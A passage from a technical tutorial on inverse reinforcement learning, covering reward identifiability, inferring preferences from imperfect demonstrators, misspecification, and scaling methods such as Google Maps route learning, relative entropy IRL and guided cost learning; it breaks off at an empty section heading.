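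Suppose every state-action pair can be reached from every other. Then, for some horizon, the system has a solution that is unique up to a constant exactly when the lengths of all loops have no common factor greater than 1. The condition fails on the checkerboard because every loop there has an even length. A single place to wait is enough to satisfy the condition, because waiting is a loop of length 1. A pair of loops with lengths 2 and 3 is also enough.

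Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer how mice value cheese, scents and traps from their behaviour in a maze should let them stay still. They also give a test for the loop condition that runs in time proportional to the number of possible transitions. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random dynamics, again requiring as many independent actions as there are possible next states.

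A taxi driver doesn't usually have a fixed number of moves left, so the result applies mostly to games and experiments with a known end. It also requires many repetitions, because the analyst has to estimate a separate policy for each number of remaining moves.

### Demonstrators under different conditions

Watching the same drivers before and after the diversion would show whether the reward with the toll is right. If 73 per cent still take road A when it leads to village Y, that reward is wrong.

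Two demonstrators who share a reward but face different dynamics, p₁ and p₂, or have different discounts, γ₁ and γ₂, give two versions of the identity:

log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′) | s, a] = log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′) | s, a]

The linear system has one equation for each state and action, and its unknowns are the two soft values of each state. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither policy, so one degree of freedom always remains. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove that the reward is identifiable up to that constant if and only if the system's matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. Cao and colleagues had found an equivalent condition that is harder to check.

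Demonstrations with different discounts can be enough to distinguish rewards, even if the environment stays the same. With a discount of 0.9, a toll of 3 leaves behaviour unchanged if 3.33 is refunded one step later. For a more impatient driver with a discount of 0.5, that refund is worth 1.67 at the time the driver chooses a road. This driver would take road A 42 per cent of the time with the toll and refund, compared with 73 per cent without them.

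Rolland and colleagues checked the condition in simulations. In 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, which is 2 × 18 − 1. On a grid of 100 squares, they recovered the reward up to a constant from two demonstrators whose moves took them in unintended directions at different rates. They also recovered it on the same grid using two different discount factors.

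These tests used exact policies. If two environments are nearly the same, the linear system can have full rank and still turn small errors in the policies into large errors in the reward. Errors in the estimated dynamics can also change the rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin, under which the condition holds for the true dynamics if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds a bound proportional to the estimation error.

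Some rewards can't be identified however many demonstrators there are. If drivers can't affect the weather, a bonus of 5 on every rainy day has no effect on their choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, when part of the state evolves independently of the actions and the rest of the state. Customer demand and stock prices are often modelled this way. Drivers' routes can be predicted without knowing a bonus that depends only on the weather, but the demonstrations can't show whether drivers are better off in the rain.

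Predicting behaviour in a new environment does not require identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits demonstrators observed in two environments also gives the right policy in a third if and only if observing a demonstrator there would not rule out any more rewards. They tested this on a grid where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. The wind makes the reward unidentifiable, but four demonstrators with different distributions of wind direction were enough to train an optimal policy for an unseen distribution.

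Another experiment modelled a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The matrix for two demonstrators had rank 552, but identifying an unrestricted reward would have required rank 799. The true reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, and restricting the reward to this form was enough to identify it exactly, with no free constant. If the sum omits an important feature, the same calculation can still return a single, incorrect reward.

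According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that suitably chosen environments identify a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale if the demonstrators are perfectly optimal instead of soft-optimal. The exception is a demonstrator with no preferences, who can act exactly like one with strong preferences. In the soft model, an indifferent demonstrator can't do this on a map without random outcomes, because equal rewards make every trip of the same length equally likely.

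### States that nobody visits

The identity requires knowing the policy in every state. A soft-optimal demonstrator takes every action with positive probability, so unlimited data would show the policy everywhere except in states that the dynamics make unreachable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, the reward is identifiable only up to shaping and arbitrary changes at states and actions that the demonstrator reaches with probability zero. For example, if the only bridge to an island is closed throughout the study, the demonstrations are consistent with any reward on the island's roads.

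With finite data, the demonstrations can also miss places that drivers could reach. Suppose that 1,000 trips pass a turning to a suburb and no driver takes it. The probability of taking it is then probably below 0.3 per cent, which puts the soft Q-value of the turn at least 5.8 below the soft value of the junction. The gap could be 6 or 600. The bound also applies only to the combined value of the turn and everything after it. A large penalty for entering the suburb can fit the data as well as smaller penalties on all its streets, but the two rewards lead to different route recommendations for someone who already lives there.

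Shared features can fill such gaps, but the estimate then depends on the assumption that drivers care about the same features in the suburb as elsewhere, which these demonstrations can't test.

### Separating preferences from irrationality

Everything so far assumes that the demonstrator is soft-optimal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what behaviour reveals without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. The analyst sees only the policy, p(R).

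Any reward is compatible with any policy, because some planner maps one to the other. Suppose that a driver always takes the motorway. Three very different descriptions fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the motorway whatever the reward | 0 for every road | The driver has no preferences |
| Takes the road with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the motorway, 0 for others | The driver likes the motorway |
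| Takes the road with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the motorway, 0 for others | The driver hates the motorway and always chooses badly |

Demonstrations from more environments don't help to choose among the three descriptions, because a planner can specify a response to each environment. The worst-case log-loss theorem for maximum causal entropy doesn't help either, because it concerns the prediction of actions, and all three descriptions predict the same actions.

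Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. A program can obtain the policy by running the simplest planner and reward that fit the behaviour, then construct any of the three descriptions in the table with a few more lines. Each description's complexity is therefore within a small constant of the minimum.

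The same reasoning applies to a realistic description of a person. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it again before acting, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish people who pursue their goals imperfectly from people who work against their goals just as imperfectly.

The size of the constant depends on the programming language, and an artificial language could make any chosen description the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also argue that a realistic description is much longer than the trivial ones, because it must specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this claim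 about length as a conjecture, and the argument about reversed rewards doesn't depend on it.

People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions about what others want and how they fail. They argue that people can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone, because the theorem applies to human observers too.

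Another reply treats human biases as the result of making the best use of limited time and computing power. This would rule out planners that work against their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's goals.

A more practical approach is to learn the planner from tasks where the analyst already knows the reward. If someone reliably chooses the cheaper of two identical train tickets, this rules out a planner that always picks the worst option. The analyst must still assume that the person plans the same way in tasks where the analyst doesn't know the reward. This assumption is much weaker than soft-optimality, but the analyst can't confirm it from the new task.

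Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore shows that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to infer rewards. It doesn't rule out inferring them given some assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann consider noisy rationality, the kind of assumption that soft-optimality makes, too strong because it doesn't account for systematic bias. They consider simplicity alone too weak, and see a large space to explore between the two. Soft-optimality does exclude the driver who hates the motorway, but it treats every departure from the best route as the same kind of noise.

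### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that an analyst fits one behavioural model to data from a demonstrator who follows another. The analyst's model is *robust* to the mismatch if every reward that fits the data under that model is equivalent to the true one. The strictest useful notion of equivalence requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

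A general lemma in the paper explains why so few mismatches pass this test. The model is robust only if the demonstrator's behaviour is what the model predicts for some reward equivalent to the true one. Rewards that rank policies the same way differ only by shaping, redistribution and scale. Shaping and redistribution don't change the soft policy, and rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing the temperature, so a wrong temperature is the only error the model is robust to. The same argument applies to a softmax over ordinary Q-values. A model that assumes perfect optimality fails the test even when that assumption is correct, because rewards with the same best policy can rank the other policies differently.

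A reward inferred with the wrong discount can lead a planner to the wrong choice. Suppose that a direct route is worth 0 to a driver, while a detour gives a reward of −1 now and 1.5 one step later, when it passes a bakery. With a discount of 0.5, the detour is worth −1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25, so the driver takes it 44 per cent of the time. An analyst who knows the immediate reward of −1 but assumes a discount of 0.9 infers that the bakery is worth only 0.83. A planner that uses 0.9 should take the detour, which is worth 0.35 under the true reward, but with the inferred reward it takes the direct route. Choosing another reward that fits the demonstrations would not help, because with a discount of 0.9 they all rank the direct route higher.

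In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild misspecification of the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They give exact conditions for the error to stay below a chosen threshold.

The logarithm in the identity is one reason for this. In the flooded-shortcut example, the true reward implies that the driver takes the shortcut about 3 times in 10²² trips. Suppose the driver also turns onto it by accident once in 200 trips. The soft model can match this rate only if the shortcut's expected return is ln 199 ≈ 5.3 below that of the safe route, but the real difference is 49.6. With the destination's reward fixed at 1, the inferred reward for a flood is then about −11 instead of −100.

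The analyst can tolerate more error in the noise model if only the best route matters. With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, the route with the highest inferred return is the one that drivers take most often. The inferred best route is therefore correct whenever drivers take their true best route more often than any other, whatever the reason for their other trips. This fits the taxi data, where the choice of noise model had little effect on the accuracy of the predicted routes.

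Researchers have tried to reduce misspecification by adding biases to the model by hand, or by learning the model of the demonstrator from data. Adding a bias by hand can help if the bias is known. In the bakery example, an analyst who uses the driver's real discount recovers the value of 1.5 exactly. Rolland and colleagues relax one part of the soft model. Their results on several demonstrators still hold if any strongly convex function replaces the entropy term. This replacement changes how probabilities respond to differences in value, but they write that it is an open question whether the added flexibility describes people better.

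### Demonstrators of unequal skill

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, a paper from May 2026, replaces the noise model with a bound on each demonstrator's performance. The analyst specifies that demonstrator k earns at most εₖ less than the best possible return. The method then keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator meets its bound.

Suppose one driver always takes route A and gets a return at most 1 below the best possible, and another always takes route B and gets a return at most 0.5 below it. A's return can then exceed B's by no more than 0.5, and B's can exceed A's by no more than 1. A third route, C, can be better than both, exceeding A's return by up to 1 and B's by up to 0.5. A maximum likelihood fit with a shared reward would instead push C's return down without limit, because neither driver ever took it. The paper likewise criticizes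 likelihood methods in general for tending to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it isn't optimal.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of surviving rewards, and always shrinks it if the new demonstrator spends enough time on previously unseen states and actions and has a sufficiently small bound. The paper also limits how far short a truly optimal demonstrator's score could fall under any surviving reward. If some mixture of the observed demonstrators visits states and takes actions at nearly the same rates as the optimal one, the shortfall is at most the total difference in those rates plus the average of the declared bounds, with rewards scaled to sum to one. Another guarantee holds even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators are varied enough that every seriously wrong reward would violate at least one declared bound.

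Experiments on grid worlds and on fine-tuning language models agreed with these predictions, and the method outperformed the baselines. But a reward that is equal everywhere always remains in the set, since every demonstrator is optimal under it, so the method needs another rule for choosing an informative reward.

The guarantees also assume that every declared bound is true. If the return of the driver on route B is 2 below the best return, a declared bound of 0.5 excludes the true reward, and observing more trips by the same driver will not make the method consider it again. The bounds have to come from knowledge of the demonstrators' skill, so they are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

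## Why exact computation fails in very large state spaces

Exact maximum causal entropy IRL goes through every state, every action and every possible next state each time the reward changes. This is feasible on a city's road network, because a map lists all the roads and shows where each turn leads, but not for most robots or for a video-game-playing program whose only input is the screen image.

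### The cost of one update

Suppose there are n states with k actions each, and each action has b possible next states. One step of the backward pass adds up n·k·b terms, and so does one step of the forward pass. For a horizon of T steps,

cost of one update ≈ 2 · T · n · k · b

The Pittsburgh taxi model has about 900,000 turns between road segments, and each turn leads to exactly one segment, so n·k·b is about 900,000. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the two passes in one update take about 1.8 billion operations for a single destination. The soft value of a road depends on where the trip ends, so every destination needs its own two passes. An update that uses 1,850 trips to different destinations takes about 3.3 trillion operations.

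These passes take far less computation than listing routes. A driver with three choices at each of 50 junctions has 7 × 10²³ possible routes, while 50 steps of both passes take only 90 million operations on the Pittsburgh map. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues reduced the computation further by considering only a class of reasonably good routes. If the dynamics were so random that any action could lead to any state, b would equal n, and each update on the Pittsburgh map would take 300,000 times as long.

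### Four separate obstacles

A problem can be too hard for the exact method in four ways, and it may have some of these difficulties without the others.

| Problem | Can a program list the states? | Does it know the dynamics? | Can it compute the partition function or soft values? | Must it replan after each reward change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh taxis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each destination |
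| Helicopter with linear dynamics and quadratic reward | No, they are continuous | Yes | Yes, by formula | Yes, cheaply |
| Small maze without a map | Yes | No | Only after exploring | Yes |
| Atari game seen through the screen | No | No | No | Yes, at great cost |

*Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) describes the standard input for Atari games as an array of 84 by 84 by 4 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. With 256 grey levels per pixel, there are 256^28,224 ≈ 10^67,970 possible arrays, so no computer could store a table with a value for each.

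Almost none of these arrays ever occur. A console that showed a new one 60 times a second for a century would show about 2 × 10¹¹ of them. But nobody can list in advance which ones will occur. Tucker and colleagues also note that the game is much simpler than its picture. In Pong, the positions and velocities of the ball and paddles, plus the score, are enough to describe the game. Ignoring the score and the paddles' speeds, 84 positions for each paddle, 84 × 84 for the ball and ten ball velocities would give about 500 million states. A table of that size is conceivable, but a program that receives only pixels must first learn to find the ball.

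Continuous states cause the same difficulty, even without images. A simulated humanoid robot has 376 state variables, and dividing each into just ten levels would give 10³⁷⁶ states.

In a small maze without a map, the difficulty is that the dynamics are unknown. The backward pass needs the probability of every next state, including after actions the demonstrator never took, but recordings don't contain these probabilities. The learner has to explore the maze or query a simulator, and either way it gets one sampled outcome at a time.

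Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, studied how many samples such a learner needs if the demonstrator is perfectly optimal. They assumed that the reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in features the learner knows. Even then, to find the full set of rewards that fit the demonstrator's behavior, the learner needs to sample the demonstrator's choices a number of times at least proportional to the number of states. This dependence disappears if the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy, so it comes from having to learn that policy state by state.

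Lazzati and colleagues therefore ask only how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return for a given reward. The answer depends on those two returns instead of a complete policy. The number of samples their algorithm needs grows with d but not with the number of states. The algorithm still relies on features that make the dynamics linear, and it isn't obvious how to find such features for a video game.

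If a program can't compute the partition function with a backward pass, it can estimate this sum from a sample of trajectories, but the sample may miss the trajectories that contribute most. Suppose there are a million trajectories, and one has a return of 20 while the rest have a return of 0. That trajectory contributes e²⁰ ≈ 485 million to the sum, and the others together contribute about 1 million. A random sample of 1,000 trajectories misses the high-return one 99.9 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then about 1/486 of the true value.

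Finally, the algorithm must plan again after every reward update, which multiplies the computation for a single plan by the number of updates. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to act, needs millions of frames to learn a good policy for one Atari reward, according to Tucker and colleagues. At a million frames per policy, 1,000 reward updates would take a billion frames, or about six months of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Gleave and Toyer also say that finding a new soft-optimal policy after every update takes an extremely large amount of computation.

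### Images as maps and images as states

A method can learn rewards from images without using images as states. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) used a convolutional neural network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, to compute a reward for every square of a map. The demonstrator moved on a 32-by-32 grid, so there were only 1,024 states, with five actions in each.

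Each training round then ran the exact backward and forward passes and compared the demonstrator's and the model's visitation frequencies on each square. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a neural network's gradients, converted these differences into changes to the weights.

If each square on such a map is red or blue, there are 2^1,024 ≈ 10³⁰⁸ possible maps. This number doesn't affect the planner, because the map stays fixed during a trip and the state is only the demonstrator's position. In an Atari game, the picture changes during play, so each picture is part of a different state.

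The network's advantage was that it could represent complicated rewards. In the Binaryworld test, a square had a positive reward if exactly four of the nine squares in its neighbourhood were blue, a negative reward if exactly five were, and zero reward otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can represent this rule. The network reconstructed the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations, although 30 per cent of the demonstrated actions were random. A Gaussian process, which assigns similar rewards to similar inputs, needed more demonstrations. On another benchmark, Objectworld, the Gaussian process did well with fewer demonstrations than the network.

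Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried giving the network only the contents of each square, so that it had to learn the neighbourhood patterns itself. This took more demonstrations, but the network performed nearly as well as it had with hand-designed features. They recommend the method for large state spaces because the time to evaluate the reward doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations. But every training round includes a sweep over all the states, and the main experiments had only about a thousand. The method removes the need to design features by hand, but it still needs a known map and a full planner.

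### Learning a reward for the world's roads

The exact method can handle much larger state spaces when the problem has the right structure. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied it, with some approximations, to a worldwide network of 200 million road segments. Their model, the Google Maps route model mentioned earlier, was trained on 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation. The average drive covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 segments.

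They learned a reward instead of a policy partly because a policy would have been too large. The best turn depends on the destination, so a policy table would have to cover every destination. With three turns per segment, it would have about 10¹⁷ entries, while a table of rewards has 600 million. A reward is also convenient for giving directions because the company can compute it once for every road and store it, then use a fast route-finding program to search for the best path when a user asks.

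To fit the computation on available hardware, Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. The models can train in parallel, but they share no parameters, so a model with little data can't benefit from data in neighbouring regions. Models did worse when tested outside their own regions, which suggests that routing preferences are partly local. Accuracy was nearly the same for small and large regions.

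They also compressed the road network in two ways. Merging removes segments where the driver has no choice. With only one exit, the log-sum-exp has a single term, so

V(s) = r(s) + V(s′)

and the program can treat the two segments as one. It adds their features together, which is exact for a linear reward but only approximate for a neural network. If the reward were −x² and each segment had x = 1, the separate rewards would total −2, but the merged segment would get −4.

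Splitting saves memory at large junctions. The program reserves space for the same number of exits at every segment, so a few large junctions waste space everywhere else. Instead of choosing among four exits with soft Q-values a, b, c and d, the driver can first choose a pair and then an exit:

log(eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ + eᵈ) = log(exp V₁ + exp V₂), where V₁ = log(eᵃ + eᵇ) and V₂ = log(eᶜ + eᵈ)

The soft value at the junction stays the same as long as the extra step has no reward and no discount. On a test network, merging and splitting together cut the number of states from 124,402 to 84,944 and made training 2.7 times faster. Merging alone made it 2.3 times faster. Accuracy barely changed.

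### Starting from the shortest paths

The 2008 algorithm starts the backward pass with a value of zero at the destination and minus infinity everywhere else. Each sweep carries information one segment further, so reaching every origin takes at least as many sweeps as there are segments on the longest of the shortest routes. Barnes and colleagues start instead with the return of the best route from each segment. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, computes these returns cheaply. The best route is one of those in the partition function, so the starting value is never too high:

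exp(best return) ≤ Σ exp(return) = exp V(s)

In the three-route network, where every route has return R, the program starts with a value of R at A and only has to add ln 3. On the road data, the new starting values made training 16 per cent faster with no loss of accuracy.

Convergence can still be slow. In the earlier example of a driver who could circle either of two blocks, each sweep multiplies the error in the partition function by 2eʳ, where r is the reward per lap. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes 23 sweeps at a reward of −1 and about 1,000 sweeps at −0.7, which is close to the point where the sum diverges. Barnes and colleagues saw large spikes in the training loss when rewards approached zero, and managed them with careful starting weights, learning rates and stopping rules.

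General-purpose solvers didn't remove the bottleneck. The soft values are the logarithms of an eigenvector's entries, so a standard eigenvector method such as Arnoldi iteration should be able to compute them. In tests, it failed far from the destination, where the entries are extremely small. At a soft value of −200, the entry is about 10⁻⁸⁷, so an error of 10⁻¹⁶, which is negligible near the destination, is much larger than the entry itself. Such errors matter because the policy depends on the ratios between these entries. For the forward pass, a direct linear solver was faster on networks of up to about 10,000 states but gave no benefit on larger ones.

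### Soft choices nearby, one route beyond

Barnes and colleagues also changed the planner. Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), starts with the best-route values and applies the soft recursion H times. Under the resulting policy, the driver chooses randomly for H steps and then follows the single best route to the destination. Finding that route requires much less computation than calculating soft values for the whole trip.

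Different values of H reproduce older methods, and the three-route network shows what changes between them.

| H | Corresponding method | Probability of the shared road at A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maximum margin planning, with the margin included in the reward | One best route, no probabilities |
| 1 | Softmax over ordinary Q-values | 1/2 |
| 2 | RHIP with a short horizon | 2/3 |
| Unlimited | Full MaxEnt IRL | 2/3 |

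The fork's extra ln 2 affects the value at A only from the second application of the recursion. If the fork were 20 segments away, it would not affect the choice at A of a planner with H = 10.

The approximation with H = 10 trained 70 per cent faster than full MaxEnt IRL and, surprisingly, also gave the most accurate routes. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many alternatives over the next part of a trip and simplify the rest. The result would also fit Mai, Chan and Jaillet's earlier objection that the standard model gives too much value to forks between nearly identical routes, since a short horizon ignores distant forks. The experiment doesn't test either explanation directly.

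### What produced the gains

The researchers counted a predicted route as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. Their main baseline was the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the share of correct driving routes rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a reported relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For two-wheelers, such as mopeds and scooters, they report a gain of 24.1 per cent, measured in nine test metropolitan areas because worldwide data was not available.

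The lead over other IRL methods was much smaller. Barnes and colleagues report 0.4 per cent for driving and 0.2 per cent for two-wheelers, or 0.23 and 0.18 percentage points. Neither difference was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.051 and 0.122). The overlap between predicted and actual routes, a second measure, did not improve significantly either.

The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of planner. The researchers compared a linear reward, a neural network, a separate weight for every connection in the road network, and a combination of the last two. These are the shares of exactly matched driving routes in the nine areas:

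| Planner | Linear | Neural network | Separate weights | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Softmax over ordinary Q-values | 45.2% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Full MaxEnt IRL | 45.2% | 45.4% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 46.3% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

The tuned baseline matched 42.7 per cent. Replacing the linear reward with the combined reward added 4.8 points under RHIP, while replacing full MaxEnt IRL with RHIP added only 0.2 points when both used the combined reward. RHIP therefore helped mainly by reducing the computation needed to train a large reward model.

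Most of the improvement from richer rewards came from the separate weights, which account for nearly all of the final model's 360 million parameters. Some of these weights correct errors in the map data. In Nottingham, a road was marked as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model learned a large positive weight for that road, which offset the mistaken penalty. This improves directions, but it doesn't mean that drivers especially like the road. A separate weight also can't help on a newly built road, because no recorded trip has used it.

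The demonstrations came from trips with navigation switched on, so they may also reflect the app's suggestions. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a learned reward may not transfer if it captures platform selection, congestion or sensor errors instead of stable preferences. Google can't release the trip data for privacy reasons, so outside researchers can't easily check how much these factors matter.

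Training the final model took 1.4 GPU-years, or about 0.4 seconds of GPU time per training trip. With one hundred GPUs, this would take about five days. Running 1,000 sweeps in each direction over the whole network for every trip would take about 10²⁰ operations, assuming three turns per segment.

### Planning-based work since then

Tran and colleagues, who searched the literature up to August 2026, still cite the Google Maps work as their example of large-scale industrial IRL. They say a main limitation of recursive route models is that each destination requires solving a separate planning problem. They suggest remedies such as reusing learned value estimates across destinations, compressing the network and starting each computation from an earlier solution. Barnes and colleagues had earlier proposed grouping trips with the same destination so that they share one backward and forward pass.

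Tran and colleagues also describe perturbed utility route choice, which works with traffic flows instead of individual choices. It finds the flow on every road between an origin and a destination by solving one convex optimisation problem. It handles overlapping routes well and needs no list of possible paths. But different combinations of individual trips can produce the same flows, so the result may not reveal any particular driver's preferences.

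Some recent experiments use far smaller networks. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses part of Shanghai's road network with 714 segments. The Google Maps network has about 280,000 times as many. The paper's reward model takes each segment's fuel use, comfort and travel time as inputs.

Methods that need less computation can sometimes predict current behaviour, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that planning with an explicit model is still necessary for predicting what people would do if the dynamics changed, such as after a road closure. The survey adds that a model estimated from limited data can make errors in the inferred reward worse. Road maps largely avoid this problem because they show directly where each turn leads.

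Barnes and colleagues write that their planner could work outside road networks wherever MaxEnt IRL is appropriate and a program can efficiently compute the best return from every state. Dijkstra's algorithm does this for roads. No comparably efficient method exists for an Atari game played from screen images, where finding a good policy for even one reward takes millions of frames.

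## Replacing the exact policy with a learned one

The gradient for fitting a reward has two halves, and only one of them is expensive. If R_θ(τ) is the return of a trajectory under the current reward, then

∇L(θ) = E_D[ ∇R_θ(τ) ] − E_π[ ∇R_θ(τ) ]

The first half is an average over the recorded trajectories. The second is an average over the trajectories of the soft-optimal policy, which changes with every reward update. A program that can't compute this policy can estimate the average from another policy's trajectories, or it can train a policy to stay close to the soft-optimal one. Most methods for large problems do some of both.

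### Reweighting another policy's trajectories

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. Gleave and Toyer derive the version that IRL needs. With deterministic dynamics, one starting state and no discounting, the soft-optimal policy produces each possible trajectory with probability p(τ) = exp R(τ) / Z, where Z is the partition function. Suppose another policy produces it with probability q(τ), and let w(τ) = exp R(τ) / q(τ). For any quantity f,

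E_p[ f ] = Σ q(τ) · ( p(τ) / q(τ) ) · f(τ) = E_q[ w f ] / Z

Setting f to 1 gives Z = E_q[ w ], and hence

E_p[ f ] = E_q[ w f ] / E_q[ w ] ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ f(τᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

These weights are *self-normalised*: dividing by their sum removes the need to know Z.

In the three-route network, the fitted reward gave route 3 a return of ln 8 and the others a return of 0. Suppose the sampling policy takes route 3 only half the time.

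| Route | exp(return) | Sampling probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/2 | 16 |

A typical sample of four trips has one on route 1, one on route 2 and two on route 3. Route 3's weighted share is then 32/40, the correct 80 per cent, and the average weight is 10, which equals Z. But small samples give biased estimates of route 3's share. With a single trip the weight cancels, so the estimate averages 50 per cent. With two trips it averages 65 per cent, and the average approaches 80 per cent as the sample grows.

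### Relative entropy IRL

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to fit a reward without knowing the dynamics. Their method looks for the distribution over trajectories that is closest to that of a baseline policy, as measured by relative entropy, among those that match the demonstrator's feature totals within a tolerance. The solution is

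P(τ) ∝ D(τ) · U(τ) · exp( θ · f(τ) )

where D(τ) multiplies the probabilities of the dynamics' outcomes, U(τ) multiplies the baseline's action probabilities, and f(τ) lists the feature totals. A sampling policy π produces the same trajectory with probability D(τ) · π(τ). The weight is the ratio of the two, so D cancels:

w(τ) = ( U(τ) / π(τ) ) · exp( θ · f(τ) )

A learner needs only a robot or simulator it can run. The cancellation also works for random dynamics, but the target distribution is then wrong. With a uniform baseline, that distribution is Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 approximation, which gave the risky shortcut a probability of 55 per cent. More samples would estimate that figure more precisely but would not correct it.

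This fault did little harm in the tests by Boularias and colleagues, two of which had random dynamics. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, ten demonstrations were enough to learn a nearly optimal policy. On a 50-by-50 grid, the method learned a reward similar to the true one from only ten uniformly sampled trajectories. A version of MaxEnt IRL that first estimated the dynamics from samples failed to recover the high reward at the goal because those estimates were inaccurate.

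The third test simulated the children's game of tossing a ball on a string into a cup. Policies trained on the learned reward always caught the ball once the method had 1,000 sampled trajectories. But each policy search started from a slightly altered recording of a human throw, so the reward only had to guide small corrections.

### Guided cost learning

A uniform sampling policy seldom stumbles on good behaviour in a long task. The ideal sampling policy is the soft-optimal policy itself, under which every trajectory has the same weight. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, moved the sampling policy towards this ideal as the reward changed. They learned a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. Each round has three steps:

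1. Run the current policy, five times per round in the simulated tests, and add the trajectories to all earlier ones.
2. Update the cost using the demonstrations and the weighted samples.
3. Improve the policy a little under the new cost plus an entropy bonus, with a limit on how far it can change.

The policy doesn't have to be optimal in any round, because the weights correct for the difference. Several extra devices made this work in practice:

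- The samples come from many successive policies, so the program divides by the average of their probabilities.
- The program adds demonstrations to the samples. Suppose a batch contains only trips on routes 1 and 2. The estimate of Z then ignores route 3, and raising that route's reward improves the apparent likelihood without limit. Finn and colleagues often saw this happen. The demonstrations' probabilities under the demonstrator's policy are unknown, so the program fits a Gaussian distribution to them.
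- One penalty discourages abrupt changes in the cost along a trajectory. Another discourages a rising cost during a demonstration, which suits tasks that make steady progress towards a goal.
- The cost network starts out passing its inputs through unchanged, and the robot's first policy roughly follows the average demonstration.

The robot experiments used a PR2, a research robot with arms, and compared the method with relative entropy IRL, both using the same kind of neural network cost function. People demonstrated the tasks by moving the robot's arm by hand. The pouring score was the percentage of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup.

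| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: policy learned with the cost | Guided cost learning: new policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish in a rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, with a simpler cost | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The method needed about 90 robot trials for the dish task and 75 to 130 for each pouring position, not counting trials used to train new policies. A cost function the researchers wrote by hand for the dish task had produced a movement so aggressive that it cracked a plate.

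The 2016 robot results were strong evidence at the time that IRL could work on a real robot with unknown dynamics, but weaker evidence that the learned cost was correct. On the pouring task, a policy trained from scratch on the final cost did much worse than the policy trained alongside it. Finn and colleagues concluded that the cost explained the demonstrations only locally, and they suggested keeping the policy and discarding the cost for such tasks. Discarding the cost means it can't be used to plan in other settings.

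### When the weights fail

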